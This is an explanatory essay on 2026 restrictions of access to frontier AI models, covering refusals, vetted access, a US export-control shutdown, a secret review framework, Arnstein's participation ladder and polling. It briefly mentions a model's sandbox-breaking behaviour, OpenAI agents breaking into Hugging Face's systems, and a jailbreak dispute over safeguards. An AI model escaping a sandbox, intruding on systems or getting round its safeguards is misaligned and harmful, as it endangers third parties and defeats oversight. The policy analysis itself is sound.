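# Public consent and public input on restricting access to advanced AI models

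## What does it mean to restrict access to an AI model?

An access restriction is any rule by a company or government that limits who may use an artificial intelligence (AI) model or which of its abilities they may use. In 2026, such rules became a public issue for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The US companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each released a new model to a small group before the general public, or kept a less restricted version for organisations they had approved. In June, the US government also intervened. Whether ordinary people agreed to these restrictions depends on what they lost access to and what counts as agreeing.

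### How people reach a model

A language model such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Hardly anyone who uses a frontier model handles the file itself. Most people type a question into an app or website, which sends it to a data centre where the model runs and then displays the answer. Programmers use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send the question along with a key that identifies the paying account. A company can offer both routes through partners. Customers can reach Fable 5.2, the public version of Anthropic's strongest model, through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as Anthropic's own platforms, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

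Whichever of these routes a person takes, the weights stay on machines that the company or its partners control, so the company can close an account, cancel a key, add a filter, or switch the model off for everybody. In June, Anthropic shut down all access to two models within days of launching them, according to AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026).

Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone, whereas a company that restricts access to a hosted model can lift the restriction later. Once the weights are public, anyone with suitable hardware can copy and run them, though for the largest models that means a rack of expensive chips. The developer can take down the download page or change the licence, but existing copies remain, and their owners can retrain them until they no longer refuse any request.

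Withdrawing a model, even a hosted one, may not undo all the effects of having offered it. While it is available, outsiders can ask it huge numbers of questions and train another model on the answers, a technique called distillation. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic says that this happens on an industrial scale and that the resulting copies can have Claude's abilities without its safeguards. The company also has a commercial interest in stopping the practice. If its claim is correct, those copies could remain in use after Claude is withdrawn.

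### From a refused question to an unreleased model

The mildest restriction is a refusal built into a public model. Companies train the model to decline dangerous requests and place filters around it, and these safeguards apply to every user. Fable 5.2 blocks penetration testing (breaking into a system, with permission, to find its weak points), writing code that exploits a flaw, and most biology research. A different Claude model answers the blocked requests. How often users are blocked depends on their work, so a microbiologist may be blocked every morning and a novelist may never be. When Anthropic launched the first Fable in June, it said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests but triggered, on average, in less than 5% of sessions. In early testing of the November version, the company counted about 55% fewer blocks than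 with the version immediately before it.

Unlike a refusal, which blocks only a request, an identity check can block a person. Anthropic's help page *Identity verification on Claude* explains that users who want certain capabilities may have to show a government-issued photo ID and take a live selfie. The ID must be the physical original, so people who have only a digital driving licence cannot pass. OpenAI also asks some users for government ID, and its help page *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* rules out exceptions.

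Another form of restriction is vetted access, which lets only approved organisations or people use a model or its less restricted version. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the clearest current example. It has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, but organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply and pass verification before they can use Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). At the end of November, Anthropic extended access to verified security teams in the US public sector through an Amazon cloud service for government work (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026). OpenAI runs a similar scheme for a specialised hacking model it introduced on 5 November (*GPT‑6 Cyber*). NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* describes the first users as a small group of vetted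 customers.

It can be unclear who counts as having access to a vetted model. Anthropic's large business customers can use Mythos 5.2 without joining the verification programme if they go through Claude Security, a product that scans their code for flaws. They get the model's bug-finding ability inside a tool that Anthropic designed. Vetting does change who controls access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* points out that the AI companies now decide which defenders get the most advanced capabilities.

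A delayed release makes the public wait for a model that the company intends to offer them. *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026) reported that Google presented Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September but gave access only to a very limited group of testers, with a focus on cyber defence. Thirteen days later, on 13 October, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. A wait that short does not seem harsher than a vetting scheme that may exclude most people for good, so a delay belongs this far up the scale only when it is long or has no stated end.

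Exclusion by nationality applies regardless of what a person asks for or how well they have behaved. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that in June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It did so through an export-control directive, which forbids supplying a technology to foreign persons without permission. Anthropic said it could not reliably keep foreign nationals out, so it blocked access for everyone, including Americans. A restriction can therefore affect more people than its wording covers. By November, Anthropic was describing Fable 5.2 as available to all users.

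The strictest restriction is not releasing a model at all. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that Anthropic at first judged its Mythos class of models too dangerous to release. It soon moved to vetted access, giving cybersecurity professionals an early version called Claude Mythos Preview. Examples of models withheld from everyone outside the developer are hard to find because outsiders may not know the models exist. Nolan notes that the public first heard of Mythos through a data leak in March, before Anthropic had announced anything.

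A developer can combine these measures by withholding a model from both the public and approved organisations for the first weeks, then releasing it to both, with fewer refusals for the approved organisations. People without the backing of an employer or laboratory can then use the new model but not everything it can do, perhaps permanently.

The companies and the government say they restrict access to prevent misuse. A model that is good at finding software flaws helps engineers repair them, but it would equally help hackers use them to attack critical computer networks. Nolan reports fears that free access would lead to more advanced cyberattacks and make it easier to develop biological weapons.

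### Going along with a rule, liking it, agreeing to it

People can relate to a restriction in several ways that are easy to confuse. Suppose the manager of a block of flats changes the lock on the roof terrace after a near-accident and gives new keys to a few tenants she trusts.

Acquiescence is the absence of objection, and it may come from agreement, from ignorance or from the lack of any way to object. Suppose a building manager locks an upstairs door and no tenant complains. One tenant thinks the lock is sensible, another never goes upstairs and has not noticed it, and a third is furious but does not know whom to write to. The manager cannot tell from their silence which of them agrees.

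Suppose she now pushes a slip under every door with the question "Do you favour keeping the roof safe?" and most tenants tick yes. This is support, which means a favourable answer to a question about a policy, given without power over the outcome. The tenants may be sincere, but the lock would have stayed even if most had ticked no, and she did not mention on the slip that some neighbours have keys.

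Consent asks for more. It is agreement given knowingly, by people who could have refused, to a particular exercise of power. The manager would have to explain, before she calls the locksmith, what happened on the roof and who will get a key, and a tenant who dislikes the plan would have to be free to keep their own. Someone who then hands the key over has consented to this lock, on this door. They have not consented to a lock on the laundry room, or to a different list of keyholders next year. (Philosophers disagree about how much knowledge and how real a choice consent requires.)

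Authorisation is permission given through a recognised public procedure, such as a statute passed by elected representatives. In the block, the nearest equivalent is a vote at the residents' general meeting, held under the building's rules. The vote binds a tenant who voted against the lock, even though she did not consent to it. It also stands if a survey the following week finds that most residents have changed their minds. A restriction can therefore have either authorisation or broad support without the other.

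The choice of words matters because these terms are easy to confuse. Continuing to use a chatbot after it refuses a question shows acquiescence in the refusal, but nothing stronger.

### Arnstein's ladder

The distinction between informing people, consulting them and sharing power with them goes back to Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a US federal programme for poor urban neighbourhoods, and she wrote with some anger about what officials were passing off as participation. She defined citizen participation as citizen power, and ranked eight kinds of official practice by how far citizens determine the result.

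| Rung | What citizens get | Arnstein's grouping |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Seats on powerless committees that exist to win their support | Non-participation |
| 2. Therapy | Treatment of their supposed failings in place of their grievance | Non-participation |
| 3. Informing | A one-way flow of information from officials | Tokenism |
| 4. Consultation | A hearing, with no assurance that it counts | Tokenism |
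| 5. Placation | A right to advise, while officials keep the right to decide | Tokenism |
| 6. Partnership | Power to negotiate and strike trade-offs | Citizen power |
| 7. Delegated power | A majority of the decision-making seats, or full managerial power | Citizen power |
| 8. Citizen control | The same, at the top of the scale | Citizen power |

Arnstein's examples show how officials can manufacture apparent agreement. In Providence, Rhode Island, residents of a neighbourhood that was half black and half white discussed a plan for six small playgrounds, four of them in the white district. Several black representatives objected. A city official replied at length about costs per square foot, most residents could not follow him, and they eventually endorsed the plan. Arnstein attributes this formal approval to futility, jargon and the official's prestige, which makes it closer to acquiescence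 than agreement.

An official in New Haven, Connecticut, told 300 residents that their meeting was an example of participation in planning. To prove it, he called for a show of hands on each part of a proposal that they had not helped to write. An observer thought that asking who favoured a health clinic was "a little like asking who favors motherhood". Arnstein is equally wary of attitude surveys. Poor mothers kept telling interviewers that they wanted playgrounds, but most did not know what else was on offer. She suspects that they would have ranked playgrounds lower had they known that free health insurance was a possibility.

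She sees some value in consultation. Planners in Denver assumed that residents overcharged by local shopkeepers needed lessons in how to shop. When asked, the residents explained that the same shopkeepers gave them credit and cashed their welfare cheques, so the planners dropped the lessons and agreed to set up credit institutions instead.

Arnstein's evidence is anecdotal, some of it second-hand, and she chose it to make a point. It shows that such things happen, but gives little idea of how often. She conceded that the ladder simplifies, since neither the powerful nor the powerless form a single bloc, and real programmes might need 150 rungs with less distinct boundaries. The ladder also measures only how much power citizens have over a decision, not how much they should have, and this limitation matters more for AI than it did for playgrounds. Someone who thinks a neighbourhood vote shouldn't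 decide who gets to use a hacking tool can still use the ladder to describe how much power the public had.

Four questions follow from it, and one can put them to any access restriction:

1. Were people told? This is the rung of informing. Timing counts, since Arnstein observed that information which arrives late in the planning leaves people little chance to influence anything.

2. Were they asked? This is consultation, and the playground surveys suggest a rider: did the people who answered know what the alternatives were?

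3. Could their answer change the result? Here lies the boundary between placation and partnership. The test is whether some answer, had enough people given it, would have stopped or altered the restriction. In Denver one did. In New Haven the hands went up after officials had already drawn up the proposal.

4. Could they appeal afterwards? Appeal is not one of the eight rungs, but the need for it comes out of a case that Arnstein files under therapy. A young doctor in Pennsylvania sent a father home with his seriously ill baby, and the baby died that afternoon. The father complained to the board of the local anti-poverty agency, which did not investigate the hospital and invited him to child-care sessions for parents. He had somewhere to complain and no one who would look into the decision. It also matters what an appeal can reach. A Claude user whose account Anthropic has banned can fill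 in a form, and the company's own staff may look at the case again, but the form is for contesting the ban on that account, and a user who objects to the rule itself needs some other route.

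## Who decided the restrictions of 2026, and was the public asked?

AI companies decided the first restrictions of 2026 on their own. From June, the US government also decided some later ones, once through a legally binding order and otherwise through requests that companies could, at least in principle, refuse.

### The first list

In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to only about 50 organisations, through an invitation-only scheme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic said publicly that the model was too good at finding security flaws to distribute more widely, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). It needed no special legal power to restrict access, because a company can largely choose its customers.

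An organisation that wanted to join had to persuade Anthropic, and Axios reported in June that many had spent two months lobbying for a place. The White House reportedly objected to Anthropic's plan to widen the group. If so, the objection was either temporary or limited, because in early June Anthropic extended access to more than 200 companies and governments. Anthropic never formally ended the limit. On 9 June, it offered the organisations already on the list an upgrade to Mythos 5 and gave everyone else Fable 5, the version with safeguards. It said it was working on a formal programme for deciding who would get the less restricted models, but gave no date.

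### An executive order, rewritten before the signing

Mythos had also worried officials. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, said on a podcast that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos". Sacks thought Amodei had frightened everybody, but acknowledged some truth in the warning (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026).

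Trump planned to sign an executive order on 21 May but called it off at the last minute. He told reporters that he did not like certain aspects of it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). Sacks and other technology leaders had reportedly phoned him before he called it off, according to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026). The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer passed it to other trusted partners. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days. The version that Trump signed on 2 June allows 30 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The executives could bargain over the terms, and the terms changed, which puts them somewhere near partnership on Arnstein's ladder,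 while members of the public had no comparable opportunity.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register as Executive Order 14409, sets up a process that is voluntary for developers at every step. A developer with a strong new model can ask the government whether it counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and defends classified networks, decides this with the help of classified tests of hacking ability. If the model counts, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

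Under the order, the 30 days run up to the release to trusted partners, so the public could wait much longer. News reports, including AsiaOne's, often describe the period as a review before public release.

Trump cited only his general authority under the Constitution and US law, not a particular statute. Just Security, a journal of law and policy, pointed out that a compulsory permit scheme would have needed one. Section 3(c), however, bars reading the order as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Another clause prevents anyone from using the order to enforce a right in court.

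Officials had 60 days to design the voluntary framework "with AI developers". The order required many agencies and advisers to take part but included no step at which the public could comment. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) told members of Congress that the order did not define its central term, "covered frontier model", and warned of gaps if large developers declined to take part or if 30 days proved too short to find the risks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards body, already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to receive major models before and after release, and those agreements did not provide for public transparency either. Three days after signing the order, Trump told the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own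 staff.

### Fable 5 goes offline

At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic received the export-control directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The directive covered foreign nationals wherever they lived, including those on Anthropic's staff. A person familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to comply. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* describes the directive as the first US use of export controls to halt public access to an AI model already on sale.

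Anthropic chose to cut off Americans as well. Lutnick had not ordered this, but it was a predictable result of an order that took effect immediately.

The directive had a firmer legal basis than the executive order. Congress gave the executive branch power over exports of sensitive technology years ago, though not with chatbots in mind. Anthropic reported only that the government had cited "national security authorities", without naming the statute or regulation. Adam Conner, who heads technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the directive flatly contradicts the order issued ten days earlier. It probably does contradict the order's spirit, but his argument is weaker on the wording, because section 3(c) limits only what that section authorises and section 5 preserves agencies' existing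 legal powers.

The two sides disagree about what had gone wrong. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that somebody had shown officials a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic said the method essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It also said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak.

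In its defence, Anthropic distinguished a narrow jailbreak, which gets some forbidden help in some circumstances, from a universal one, which unlocks most of what the safeguards are meant to block. It said that its own staff and outside testers, including the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute, had attacked Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch, and that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. It conceded that somebody probably would eventually, so it monitored use and kept customers' data for 30 days to spot and stop attacks. The company argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no developer could release anything.

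Sacks gave the administration's side on X that weekend. He wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had been testing Fable and came forward with a jailbreak. By his account, the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or take the model down, and "Dario refused". Sacks found it odd that a company known for its concern with safety would dismiss the finding as not serious. His point is fair, and Anthropic's statement does not fully address it. The company had itself called Mythos too risky for general release, and Fable was a Mythos model with added safeguards, so a flaw in those safeguards mattered more than the same flaw would have in a weaker model. Anthropic's answer is that the jailbreak exposed nothing specific to Mythos.

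The partner was reportedly Amazon. IBTimes UK reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the treasury secretary and other officials that his researchers had prompted Fable to produce information useful for cyberattacks. It is unclear whether the government had asked for the test. Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor and main cloud supplier, but it also competes with Anthropic for business customers, so it could have had a motive to help Anthropic or to hurt it. An Amazon spokesperson said that governments often sought the company's advice on security risks. Anthropic has not publicly accused Amazon of bad faith.

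Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the government's action. That is one expert's impression of his profession, and he works for an AI security firm, but he had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and so had seen much more of the evidence than the public had.

The other factual dispute is whether officials gave Anthropic a chance first. Fortune's source said the company had not been told earlier of a national security threat, while Sacks said Amodei turned down a request. IBTimes UK mentions several calls in which Amodei told senior officials that the bypass was narrow, but does not make clear whether they came before the letter. If they did, the company had some warning. If they came afterwards, "refused" is an odd description of what happened. Both accounts could be honest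 if Amodei thought he was discussing a technical finding while officials thought they were giving an ultimatum.

### Eighteen days

Access returned in two stages. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that its work with the government had "yielded significant progress" and that it could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Fable remained unavailable, although it had more safeguards than Mythos. This order makes more sense given who would use each model. Anthropic described the Mythos group as a small number of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but had said that Fable reached hundreds of millions of people.

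The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored both models the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The outage lasted about 18 days for most users.

The reason the restrictions ended is harder to establish than the date. Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, had met Lutnick and other senior officials, and people familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that the government would lift the restrictions once Anthropic had dealt with its security concerns. When the government began lifting them, Wingrove and Metz could not say what the company had done to satisfy those concerns. GovCon Wire, a trade publication, lists four commitments that Anthropic made to the government, including one to expand pre-release access and evaluation. A Commerce Department spokesman said that officials had worked to keep America ahead in AI while safeguarding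 its security. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick's post on X, which said that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Trump had signed an order four weeks before the post that disclaimed any requirement for approval.

Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a statutory process that was transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts. It said the government had not followed such a process in this episode, and it also disputed the evidence.

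### A request to OpenAI

On the day Mythos 5 began to return, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol and limited it to roughly 20 customers, whom it did not name. OpenAI made the decision jointly with the government, but reluctantly. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the decision "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch until the government asked for a limited preview. OpenAI said it did not want this process to become the long-term default.

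No one reported a Commerce directive to OpenAI this time, and the framework under the executive order was not yet finished. The only legal basis was a request, which OpenAI agreed to two weeks after seeing what had happened to its main rival.

Accounts differ on how much the government chose. OpenAI said it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government, which could mean only that it handed over a list. AsiaOne reported that only customers approved by the administration could use the model. The published reasons are not entirely consistent either. OpenAI said that Sol was better at finding and repairing flaws than at carrying out attacks and did not cross the company's own risk threshold, so it could have gone ahead under its own rules. Yet it also said it had chosen a phased release because of uncertainty about unforeseen risks. The White House said only that it was continuing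 to collaborate with AI companies on the technology's challenges.

Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who co-wrote a bipartisan bill to regulate AI, complained that appointees were deciding access company by company: "No law. No process. No oversight." The limit ended 12 days after it was announced, when the administration approved a broad launch by OpenAI, according to an 8 July Axios report cited by the Center for American Progress.

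In mid-July the issue shifted from single models to standing lists of approved companies. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report, based on two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now dictating which companies could use restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Each developer had previously drawn up its own list, Anthropic under Project Glasswing and OpenAI under a similar programme called Daybreak. According to the report, both lists now needed government approval through a programme called Gold Eagle.

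The White House replied that participation was voluntary. CNBC's two unnamed sources disagreed, but both claims could be true, because a company can volunteer for a scheme that gives officials the final say over its customers. Neither the sources' account nor the White House's one-word answer establishes how often officials removed a name from a list, or whether they ever did.

### Licensing without a licence

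By this point several critics were describing the arrangement as licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay published on 26 June by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the political right, took the withdrawal of Fable and the limit on GPT-5.6 as confirmation of its author's prediction. That prediction, made when Trump signed the order, was that a supposedly voluntary testing programme would turn out to be a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The essay's main complaint is that nobody knew what a company had to do to get its licence. Even the administration did not seem to know what standards would make it comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos.

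Conner reached a similar view from the left. He grants that no single step amounted to licensing, but argues that together they did, because the administration was now setting the standards that models must meet, choosing who got early access and deciding when the public could use them. After Fable, every developer knew what might follow if it declined a request, so the threat did not need repeating. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the result a "shadow AI policy", made up of case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

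To illustrate the danger, Conner imagines officials secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out its Democratic counterpart. This is a hypothetical, and he offers no evidence that anything like it happened. He also accepts that the move against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But he worries that outsiders could not tell a legitimate restriction from a vindictive one. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after the two fell out over limits on military use of the company's models, which made it easy to suspect that the export controls were a reprisal. The dispute does not prove that they were, and the request to OpenAI, which had no such feud, counts somewhat against that reading.

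The argument against calling the restrictions licensing is largely legal. A licence is mandatory, and no developer broke any law by releasing a model without asking. The order explicitly disclaims licensing, and the White House has consistently called the arrangement voluntary. That description is fair on paper, at least for a company that has not received a letter from Commerce. The distinction made little practical difference to people waiting for a model, because GPT-5.6 went on general release after the government said it could.

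### The framework that stayed secret

The framework that might have supplied the missing rules was due on 1 August. Officials finished it on time, but the White House declined to disclose its contents, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

On 4 August, officials went through the framework with companies in Washington. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three people familiar with the discussions, who said that only participating companies would get the details. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that the companies had received an earlier draft and sent back edits. It also reports that at one such meeting in early August, the White House showed the final text but did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so even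 the companies that had read the rules were working largely from memory. Semafor, writing on the day of the August meeting, understood that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen any details. Axios' version is later and more specific, but both rest on unnamed sources. The accounts also differ on whether the text was final, as Forlini (2026) describes what the companies reviewed that day as the current draft.

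The public knows the framework's contents only through leaks. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) cites sources who describe a covered model as one that is closed-source (its developer keeps the weights private), has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". It excludes open-weights models and explicitly states that nothing in it restricts them after release. It also has no process for companies to tell the public when an unreleased model causes a real-world incident. That omission became conspicuous after July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

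The executive order classifies the hacking tests that trigger a review, since publishing them would help a developer who wanted to stay just under the threshold and perhaps give an attacker ideas. But it does not classify the framework, and a document that sets out who is eligible, how long a review takes and how a company can dispute the outcome would not obviously help a hacker.

The framework's secrecy also divided the industry. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argued that the big firms had read the rules, while developers of open-source models had largely missed the preview. A coalition of groups from left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, and several senators had also written to the administration with questions about it. On 10 September, CBS News reported that it was still unpublished (*White House framework for testing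 AI models remains hidden*).

Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions*, an article published by the legal publication Lawfare on 13 October, that outsiders could not establish, among other things, which models the framework covers, who has access to the framework, and whether it stops a company from sharing a model with other governments. There is no sign that the White House published the framework between then and early December.

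### From September to December

The next two restrictions came from companies. OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations in early September and planned to add paying ChatGPT users within days. It restricted the model's strongest hacking abilities to a small group because of the risk of cyberattacks. Google's 13-day limit on Gemini 4 Argon followed at the end of the month. Each company used its ordinary freedom to decide when and to whom it sells. Both models are closed and near the top of the field, so they seem close to the leaked definition of a covered model. But without the framework's text, nobody outside the process can check whether it applied to them or whether officials influenced the timing.

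On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, he told federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire outside auditors and set up a board committee to review the audits. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal means of enforcement, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

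On 3 December, officials met the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) and agreed dates. The companies are to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls and aim to hold the first board review of compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord covers whether models behave safely and whether someone independent checks that they do. None of the published dates concerns who may use a model, how officials choose trusted partners or what an excluded person can do about it. But unlike the framework, the accord is public, and outsiders can see in January whether the companies kept to it.

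### Who had a say

The table applies the four questions to each restriction. "No" means neither the company nor the government announced such a step for the general public.

| Restriction | Were people told? | Were they asked? | Could their answer change the result? | Could they appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | Yes, by Anthropic | No | No, though organisations could lobby for a place | No |
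| Executive Order 14409 and its framework (June to August) | Of the order, yes; of the framework, only through leaks | No, though companies sent edits | No, though companies' objections apparently did | No; the order gives nobody a right to enforce |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 directive (June) | Yes, by Anthropic, as access ended | No | No, though Anthropic negotiated | No; only Anthropic had officials to argue with |
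| GPT-5.6 Sol (June to July) | Yes, but not who the approved customers were | No | No | No |
| Government approval of partner lists (July) | Only through press reports | No | No | No |
| GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon (September to October) | Yes, by the companies | No | No | No |

Nearly all the qualifications in the table concern companies. Executives appear to have got the review period shortened before Trump signed the order, Anthropic got its models back by talking to Lutnick, and the larger developers reportedly edited the framework. Ordinary users of Fable could complain to Anthropic, which agreed with them but could only keep negotiating.

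Voters elected the president who issued the order, which gives him authority to act, but it is hard to read the election as a verdict on access to AI models. Trump had campaigned on repealing his predecessor's executive order on AI, which he said was hindering innovation. As Conner points out, the regulatory parts of that order were small compared with what Trump's own administration went on to do.

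On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials to coordinate federal policy. Crowell & Moring report that it will work with consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies. It must report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027. Its task at its first meeting, at the end of October, was to consider how existing laws, particularly liability law, could hold AI companies to account. The force may therefore consult consumers about what companies owe them when a model does harm before it consults them about whether they can use the model.

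## What do people say when pollsters ask them?

Neither the companies nor the government asked the public about any of these restrictions, but pollsters asked Americans closely related questions throughout 2026. The best-timed poll was the *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) by Verasight, which runs surveys for academics, news organisations and businesses. It questioned 1,690 US adults on 18 and 19 June. Anthropic had switched off Fable 5 six days earlier to comply with the export-control directive, and users did not know when it would return.

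Most respondents (81%) thought federal officials should be able to stop a company releasing a system "found to pose a risk". When the government and AI companies disagree about safety, 49% wanted the government to have the final say, 15% chose the companies and 35% were not sure. Asked about the dispute then in the news, 30% trusted the government more to determine whether "the model" was safe, 14% trusted Anthropic more, and 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

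Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), which announced the results, put the government's two-to-one lead in a heading but did not mention the 56% who took no side. The ratio is correct, but it compares two minorities. The percentages correspond to about 510 people for the government, 240 for Anthropic and 950 for neither. If everyone had been made to choose, Anthropic would have needed about 64% of those 950 to draw level. That seems unlikely given that those who took a side favored the government, but they are a poor guide to how the rest would have chosen, because people who follow a dispute can differ a good deal from people who don't.

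The article also gives the survey dates as 18 to 29 June, perhaps because it came out on the 29th. Another summary, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), has the right dates and does report the 56%, but it gives 80% for the blocking power and 16% for the companies' final say. These one-point differences probably come from rounding. The date error matters slightly more, because anyone who answered after 26 June might have heard that Mythos 5 was coming back.

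Many people took no side, which is not very surprising given that only 51% of the sample had heard of Claude and about 9% had used it in the previous month. If anything, 44% is a surprisingly large share to have a view on who should judge the safety of one of its versions.

The 81% is hard to interpret. The blocking question had no "not sure" option, so people without a view had to count as supporters or opponents. It also didn't cover the point in dispute. Anthropic accepted a power to block systems in principle but thought that this particular jailbreak was minor. Someone who supports blocking a system "found to pose a risk" could take either side, depending on how serious a risk they had in mind and who they thought should make that finding.

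### When the company wanted the limit

Earlier in the year, Anthropic and the government had taken opposite sides in a dispute, with the company defending limits on the use of its model and the government trying to remove them. In late February, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic a deadline to let the military use Claude more broadly. The company refused to drop its conditions that Claude not be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

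More people sided with AI companies than with the military. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports on a Morning Consult poll of 1,976 adults, commissioned by the think tank. In it, 53% would let AI companies restrict how others use their technology, including for surveillance or autonomous weapons, while 29% would make them give the military full access. Two weeks later, Change Research asked 1,541 registered voters a similar question but added a middle option (*Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use*, 2026). In that poll, 42% backed the company's right to decide, 23% a compromise between the two sides, and 17% the military's right to use the technology regardless. Asked about the dispute between Anthropic and Hegseth, 47% sided with Anthropic, 31% sided with Hegseth, and 21% were not sure.

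Anthropic polled ahead of the Trump administration in March and behind it in June. One explanation is that people favour whichever side wants a limit, in which case their opinion of Anthropic may not have changed.

Some experimental evidence supports this explanation. In December 2025, before either dispute, Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including about 2,000 in the United States, for *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Each person saw pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether government or technology firms were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Mixing these features across many proposals, a method called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate how much each feature changes people's choices. People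 were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. Putting government in charge instead of firms made only about a quarter as much difference. On average, people seemed to care more about how cautious the rules were than about who ran them. However, the proposals concerned AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, so a preference for "safety" is only indirect evidence of people's views on withholding a model from the public.

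The explanation does not fit Republicans. In March they backed Hegseth over Anthropic by 62% to 14%, although he wanted fewer limits. In June they trusted the government over Anthropic by 38% to 9%, and by then the government wanted more limits. Both times they sided with the administration. The explanation fits Democrats much better. They backed Anthropic by 78% to 4% in March, but in June more of them trusted the government than the company, even though they strongly disapprove of the president. Both explanations may be right, but for different voters.

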